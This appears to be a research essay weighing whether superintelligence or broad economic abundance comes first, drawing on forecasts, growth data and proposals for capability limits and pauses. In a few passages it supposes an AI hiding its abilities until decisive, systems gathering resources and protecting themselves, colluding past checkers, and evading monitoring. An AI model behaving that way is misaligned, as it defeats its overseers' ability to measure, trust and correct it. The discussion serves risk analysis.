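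Suppose an AI learns to drive perfectly in 2027, regulators take four years to approve it, and superintelligence arrives in 2029. The driving AI would arrive before superintelligence, as Christiano would expect, but it wouldn't contribute to output until 2031. Slow adoption has the same effect even without a legal barrier, for instance if a hospital has a ten-year contract for its old software.

Regulation matters most for things like cars, medicine and building. Nobody needs a licence to use a model to write software or draft a report, and by July 2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year. So Yudkowsky is probably right that rules and habits will delay a large part of the gains, but they can't easily delay all of them.

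He also thinks an AI with dangerous aims might hide its abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, and its IQ doubles every six months, so it would only have to hide for a year. Hiding could conceal the last stage of progress, but it doesn't explain why earlier and weaker AI would have failed to make anyone richer.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most deeply about whether AI's ability itself will grow gradually. Yudkowsky compares the first truly intelligent machine to the first nuclear bomb, which was not preceded by a slightly weaker bomb that could destroy a slightly smaller city. He also points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to people, but only people built spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for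 their ability to build things, so it could miss a small change that would have made them much better at it. He argues that AI companies constantly look for usefulness, so they would find such changes early.

Results since then give each of them some support. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index have risen fairly steadily over many models, as Christiano would expect. But a model's usefulness can jump even when its ability improves gradually. Cutting a model's errors from 3% of steps to 0.1% raises its chance of finishing a hundred-step job from 5% to 90%. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar jump on its hardest network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

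### Kokotajlo's case against using output

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), written before either of his scenarios, that economic output is a poor guide to how close dangerous AI is. He was interested in the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities, and each after its own delay, so he saw no reason to expect them at the same time.

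Cost is one reason superintelligence might arrive before abundance. An AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces to speed up the whole economy. But Kokotajlo suggests that a single very capable AI could be worth $1 million a day as the power behind a political faction. He also imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that pace, the AGI's hourly cost would be about $770 after one year and $59 after two, so it would take roughly two years to compete with an ordinary professional on price.

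Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, less time than many products need to take over a market. Kokotajlo warns against relying on this comparison, and he accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

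His argument shows that slow growth is weak evidence that superintelligence is far away. It doesn't show that superintelligence will come before abundance, because an AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to cause a point of no return.

### Forethought's three paths

*The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, December 2025) describes three orders in which AI might change the world. In the first, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's, with the same institutions and roughly the same incomes.

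In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks across many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people. Some owners become enormously rich, and many workers lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, after society has had some experience with capable machines.

Forethought calls the remaining path "epistemics first", meaning that AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. A town deciding whether to build a dam might consult AI forecasts with a published record of accuracy, the way people now check the weather forecast. The same systems could also mislead people. This path could come before both superintelligence and abundance, because better decisions don't require anyone to be rich.

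Forethought doubts the silent path because today's AI already seems almost powerful enough to cause large changes, and technologies rarely improve in big jumps, so systems short of AGI should have time to make a difference. Adoption can also be quick once a technology is good enough. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* cites smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation, which all went from rare to widespread in less than a decade. About a billion people were using chatbots every week within three years of ChatGPT's release.

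These are good reasons to expect people to notice AI, but weaker reasons to expect it to make them much richer before superintelligence arrives. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every week without producing anything more. Less than a decade is fast for a technology, but slow compared with a forecast of superintelligence in three years. Forethought thinks the effects of recursive self-improvement would be more continuous than some stories imply, but even a continuous process can finish before most firms have changed how they work.

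The silent path in its strictest form is already unlikely, because too many people are paying for AI and arguing about it. Superintelligence could still arrive before AI noticeably changes household incomes. Forethought adds that people could influence the order, for example by investing in forecasting tools before AI research is fully automated. This influence may be the most practical reason to study the question, since a slower route would leave more time to prepare.

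### Ordinary jobs or research first?

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a more detailed case that the economy would come first, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued against the view that an intelligence explosion leads to an industrial one, which *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* calls the standard narrative.

They first argue that little of past growth came from formal research. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about the same, so research accounts for only a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The economy also spends about 20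 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do both would earn far more from ordinary jobs.

They also think most research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The others require things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine work. They expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, with several disruptive waves of automation before growth or technology explodes.

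The argument about value is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't settle which work AI will take over first. Very few people do AI research, so a company could automate it early even if most of the money came later from automating other jobs. Private research often benefits other firms more than the one that paid for it, and Erdil and Barnett see this as a reason for companies to use AI elsewhere. That applies less to an AI company, which can use a better algorithm in its own next model.

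AI research is also unusual in that nearly all of it happens on computers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Meanwhile, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most American firms were not using AI intensively or at all. So at at least one company, AI research has been automated well ahead of the wider economy, whereas Erdil and Barnett expected the opposite for research in general.

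Their doubts about what happens next may hold up better. They argue that AI research needs experiments as well as thought. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in US manufacturing at 0.7. If labour is as hard to substitute for experiments in AI research, software alone might improve less than tenfold before a shortage of computing power stopped the acceleration. Companies would then need more chips, which would require more factories and paying customers. That would give the rest of the economy time to catch up before superintelligence arrived, even if automated researchers came first.

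### What the economy showed by December 2026

AI's effect on output is still small. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%. The figure is so low mainly because companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. Furman finds that the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6% and has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If share prices fell back, much of this gain could disappear.

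These figures cover spending on AI and leave out any productivity gains from using it. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". His estimate of the effect of spending may also be too low. Furman explains in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve model he used tends to give small responses, partly because its numbers come from calmer periods.

PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (August 2026) gives a much larger estimate. With growth at 2%, a third would be about 0.7 percentage points in one year, more than twice the total effect Furman attributes to data centres. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because an estimate that counts spending on chips without subtracting imports would be higher than his. In either case, a new data centre doesn't improve living standards until it helps to make something people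 want.

Productivity is the better place to look for signs of abundance, but the evidence has been contested all year. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that firms were moving up a J-curve, in which productivity lags while firms reorganise around a new technology and rises once they have learned to use it. US productivity growth had doubled in 2025.

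But measured productivity can rise without any improvement in methods. If a restaurant's staff serve 60 customers instead of 40 because more people came in, each worker produces more, but their methods are no better. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for this effect and for the amount of capital. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. The Federal Reserve staff paper likewise concludes that AI's effect on productivity so far is small, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. I find this more convincing than the liftoff story, although most of the paper's analysis dates from June and would miss anything that changed in the autumn.

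Studies disagree about how AI has affected jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects in the United States as small and somewhat mixed. Broad automation should have much more visible effects than these.

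Only AI revenue has grown at anything like the pace of AI's abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, a growth rate of roughly eightfold a year. If revenue measured all of AI's output and that rate continued, Christiano's prediction would fail, because the dividing line was a tripling. But such growth rarely lasts, and $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output.

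The reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI revenue as probably the biggest question. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy, the four-year doubling very likely comes first. If revenue triples each year, it would be about $520 billion at the end of 2027 and would pass $20 trillion only in 2031. If it grows eightfold each year, it would be about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2027, or 2% of world output. In either case, a superintelligence that arrived at the end of 2027 would come before AI had become a large part of the economy.

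METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best model of February 2026. An economy growing at 2% a year gets 6% larger in that time. This contrast is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it seems, because both he and Christiano can explain an economy in which AI has had little visible effect so far. In the threefold row of the table above, AI's output is only about 1% of people's output four years before the first one-year doubling.

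### Two timelines

To compare the two orders, suppose first that AI automates research before other work. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030. Average income grows by 2% in 2027 and by 4.7% a year after that, within the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. The increase is also consistent with Erdil and Barnett's concession that an AI used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth.

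Now suppose broad automation comes first. AI gradually takes over ordinary jobs, and average income grows by 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, 6% from 2030 to 2032, 12% from 2033 to 2035, and 20% from 2036 to 2039. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation.

| | Research leads | Broad automation leads |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 2030 | 2040 |
| Average income at the end of 2029 (start of 2027 = 1) | 1.12 | 1.09 |
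| At the end of 2032 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| At the end of 2035 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| At the end of 2039 | 1.77 | 3.79 |
| Average income has doubled by | 2042 | 2036 |

If research leads, superintelligence arrives about twelve years before average income doubles. If superintelligence removed bottlenecks faster and growth rose to 20% from 2033, average income would double in mid-2035, still five years after superintelligence. With average growth of 4.7%, a typical household whose income grew at only half that rate would wait until 2057 for it to double.

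If broad automation leads, income nearly quadruples before superintelligence arrives. Output also doubles between 2036 and 2039, so Christiano's prediction would hold if output then doubled in 2040 alone. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected faster growth than this, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that they expected the economy to double every year or two. But Erdil and Barnett also expect automation to displace workers on a large scale. Average income could double by 2036 while people who lost their jobs became poorer, which wouldn't be abundance as this report defines it.

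Broad automation can stay ahead for thirteen years only if research remains hard to automate, or short of computing power, while AI learns to do most other work. That would be surprising if AI research remains one of the things AI does best. The research-led timeline depends on superintelligence arriving before the companies run out of money for chips. If it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, computing power could keep growing at its recent pace only if revenue from the rest of the economy paid for it, which would require broad automation to catch up.

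### What would tell the two apart

Average income won't help much to distinguish the two timelines for a while, because it differs between them by only about 2% at the end of 2032. How companies use their chips should be informative much sooner. Epoch AI reported in October that the data centres companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If companies rent most of that capacity to banks, shops and insurers, broad automation is more likely to lead. If they keep a growing share for their own research and hold back their best models for longer, that suggests research will lead.

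Tests of whole jobs would help too. When Epoch AI tested models, they couldn't invent training methods as good as people's. If they could do so by the end of 2027 but still failed at ordinary office work, the automation of research would clearly be ahead. If they were instead running payrolls and settling insurance claims with little supervision, but still needed people to choose their experiments, Erdil and Barnett would look right.

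Broad automation should appear in the official statistics as higher productivity in industries that don't make software or chips. The San Francisco measure would be more convincing evidence than output per hour. If it grew by more than 2% a year for two or three years without a boom in demand, the growth would be hard to attribute to anything except better methods. Falling employment among workers of all ages in exposed jobs would also be evidence of automation, provided that employment in jobs with little exposure held steady, since a recession would reduce both.

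Rising AI revenue is limited evidence of which would come first, because a company trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible also needs customers to pay for its chips. Who those customers are matters more. If most of the new revenue comes from software firms and other AI developers, it is compatible with either order, but hundreds of billions of dollars a year from hospitals, builders and shops would be difficult to explain unless AI had already begun to change the rest of the economy.

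## Could either arrive without the other?

Asking which comes first assumes that both will come. Ordinary AI tools and robots could bring abundance without superintelligence if they made most goods cheap. Superintelligence could also arrive without leading to abundance if its owners kept the gains, poor countries couldn't afford the machines, or people lost control of it first. Companies and governments can influence the outcome by slowing some kinds of AI and speeding up others.

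### Abundance from tools

Much of abundance requires only machines as capable as a competent adult. A robot that fixed pipes as well as an ordinary plumber, for a tenth of the price, would make plumbing cheap without being better than the best plumber at anything. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though AI can do only half of the economy's work tasks.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, turns this idea into a proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that companies should build tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but that is its only job and it takes no actions of its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive.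 Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, has also argued for tool AI.

The engineer Eric Drexler would allow much more capable systems. In *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), he described AI as a growing set of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that such services could reach superintelligent levels and stay under human direction. If a government wanted a million homes, several AI systems would propose plans and others would look for faults. People would choose a plan, and separate systems would carry out its parts, each with a fixed budget and deadline. A system whose job ends when the wiring is finished would have little reason to gather power for later, and the systems checking and monitoring the work would make it hard for the others to collude. Drexler points out that people reached the Moon through organisations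 like this, although nobody understood the whole project.

Drexler's world contains superintelligence as forecasters define it, because its systems together outperform the best people, but it has no autonomous superintelligence. His argument is therefore about keeping control, whereas Aguirre's proposal would mean abundance without superintelligence.

Competition is the main problem for both. If an AI takes ten minutes on each step of a project and a person takes an hour to approve each one, a hundred steps take about 117 hours. A rival who skips the approvals finishes in about 17. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler says little about the cases in which people would want agents.

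Drexler replies that the prospect of abundance weakens the incentive to race. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. If every tenfold gain matters equally to them, keeping half of the larger total is worth 3 such gains, and seizing 90% of it is worth 3.26. Racing for the larger share is worse than settling for half if it has more than an 8% chance of leaving both sides where they are today. This reasoning should persuade leaders who want wealth, but not those who mainly want to be ahead of the other side. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't solve the security problem, and says countries would also need strong defences and ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

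Some gains, such as a cure for ageing, may also depend on connecting ideas from many fields in ways that neither people nor narrow AI tools can. And tools good enough to bring abundance would help with AI research too, so superintelligence would become easier to build every year and people would have to keep choosing not to build it.

### Who would own the gains?

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do essentially all work. Full automation raises growth in these models but lowers the share of income that goes to workers. That share could fall to zero, according to Central Banking's *AI could trigger explosive growth*.

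Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 an economy produces. If output grows tenfold to $1,000 and their share falls to 5%, they earn $50, less than before. Redistribution could easily fix this. Even if wages vanished, 6% of the new output would replace everything workers used to earn, and governments in the United States already collect about a quarter of output in tax. The difficulty is political, because a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may care less about what everyone else wants.

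Machines also can't make more of some things. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the same people bid for the same beachfront houses, and the prices rise about tenfold too. Only one person in ten can be in the top tenth of anything. Human attention is also limited, though less obviously. If two people earn the same, an hour of one person's time costs the other about an hour's pay, however rich they both become.

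Abundance only requires most goods to become cheap, so a shortage of beachfront houses or prestige doesn't prevent it. A shortage of ordinary housing might, because housing is many families' largest expense. Superintelligence could design taller buildings and faster trains, which would put more homes within reach of a city, but a town council could still refuse permission to build those homes.

### Countries that can't afford the machines

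In 1800, income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali, and today it is about 25 times higher. Rafael Proenca, who makes grants to help poor countries grow, opens *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* (2026) with this comparison. He expects AI to widen such gaps again, at least at first.

This is partly because robots save less money where wages are low. In Proenca's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. That worker costs $65,000 in Seattle but only $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, so the robot is worth buying only in Seattle. If the price of robots halves every three years, they become worth buying in Lilongwe about 15 years later than in Seattle.

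In his central scenario, Proenca assumes a ten-year lag. Rich economies automate fully over 15 years and end up growing by about 18% a year. By the end of the period he models, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, explains how a poor country could stay poor. Robots in rich countries undercut its cheap labour, so it exports less and earns fewer of the dollars it needs to buy machines. High returns in rich countries draw investment away and push up the interest the poor country pays. The first wave of AI mostly does office work, which is of limited use in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people farm. Proenca calls this close to the worst case. He thinks poor countries should do everything they can to acquire AI-equipped machines. Tadepalli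 (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, agrees, and considers the cost of importing these machines the most important barrier.

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Its *World Development Report 2026* recommends cheap "small AI" that works over text messages and basic phones, and says AI is already giving farmers better weather forecasts. But wide access may not be enough. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that catching up depends more on a country's capacity to use new knowledge productively.

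Proenca and the World Bank could both be right, since a farmer with better forecasts can become richer while falling further behind farmers in America. In Proenca's model, poor countries follow the same path as rich ones and still reach abundance, but ten years later. He concedes that this is probably too optimistic. A commenter on his draft, Rasmus Andersen, pointed out that much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity. The model also assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, cheap labour keeps its value, and poor countries could specialise in the work machines do badly.

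### Losing control before the gains arrive

A superintelligence with aims of its own might produce enormous amounts of what it wanted and very little of what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in a 2025 book, think it would kill everyone. OpenAI's leaders worry even about an AI that shares human aims, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

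If abundance takes years to arrive after superintelligence, people have to stay in control throughout that time. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and average income doubles in 2042. If the risk of losing control is 2% each year, people have a 78% chance of still being in control when income doubles. If the risk is 5% each year, that chance falls to 54%. But most of the danger might come in the first few months, before anyone understands the new system, in which case delays in building factories would add little to it.

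Drexler accepts that a system pursuing an unlimited goal would probably gather resources and protect itself, but thinks designers can avoid building such systems. He may be right about careful designers, but a single careless company might cause a catastrophe.

### Speeding up some uses ahead of others

To influence the order, Forethought suggests shifting money and effort toward uses that contribute little to building superintelligence, such as tools that help people coordinate. It also thinks people today should pay particular attention to the early changes, because later researchers can work on the later ones, probably with a lot of help from AI.

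These tools could better prepare people for superintelligence, but faster adoption alone probably can't bring abundance by 2030. Even doubling average income by then would take growth of 26% a year. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 but wants abundance first would therefore have to support delaying superintelligence.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one way to do that in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The worry is fair if each company judges its own safeguards,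 but less so if outsiders do.

The companies would also need a way to measure how smart a system is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, among other measures. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Researchers often report the same information as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity.

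Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the attempt but doubts loss as a measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that loss measures only the first stage of training, not what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The table compares loss with Anthropic's capability index for several OpenAI models, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

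| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At their pace before October 2025, Anthropic's models took about a year and a half to gain that much. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

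Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how well AI can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to check its safety practices and track such measures. If these measures worked, an agreement could hold AI near the level of top human experts while businesses learned to use it, but it wouldn't stop companies that refused to sign.

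### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

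(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This conclusion depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the longer life worth only 1.8 times the shorter one and lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk is 33% even without discounting.

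Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Rearranging the formula in his simplest timing model shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is how fast research lowers the risk. The table shows the best delay using his death rates and no discounting.

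| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today aren't old. With that death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months.

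In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn more during that pause than in the same time beforehand because they could test the real system. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead to pause without a treaty, though Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months long.

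He also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Proenca's work complicates this argument for poor countries, whose people would face the same extinction risk as everyone else but might wait an extra decade for much of the benefit.

The biggest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, and he warns in the forum version of the paper that it also leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

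### How a slowdown would change both dates

Many of the early dates for superintelligence assume no deliberate slowdown, but a pause might delay it by less than the length of the pause. Suppose companies stop training larger models and improving algorithms for two years but keep buying chips, so their computing power still grows 2.5-fold a year. Normally, algorithms would also improve threefold a year, so effective compute would grow 7.5-fold. After the pause, the companies have 6.25 times as much computing power, equivalent to about 11 months of normal progress. If they can use it all at once, superintelligence arrives about 13 months late. Bostrom lists this sudden catch-up among the ways a pause could make AI more dangerous.

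The effect on abundance depends on what people slow down. If they pause only the training of new models, businesses can keep learning to use the ones they have. Taxing data centres or restricting chips would slow everyday use as well. The table starts from the research-led timeline, with growth of 2% in 2027, and shows what a ten-year delay to superintelligence might do.

| | Superintelligence arrives | Average income has doubled by |
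|---|---|---|
| No delay, growth of 4.7% from 2028, then 20% from 2033 | 2030 | 2035 |
| No delay, growth of 4.7% from 2028 | 2030 | 2042 |
| Ten-year delay, growth of 4.7% from 2028 | 2040 | 2042 |
| Ten-year delay, growth of 8% from 2028 | 2040 | 2036 |

The last row is the only one in which income doubles before superintelligence arrives, and it requires weaker AI to produce growth well above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. If superintelligence would raise growth to 20%, delaying it by ten years, with growth of 4.7% in the meantime, would make people wait seven years longer for their income to double. If superintelligence wouldn't raise growth, the delay wouldn't lengthen that wait. The pause of a few months that Bostrom often favours would barely change when superintelligence arrives or when income doubles, so superintelligence would still come first.
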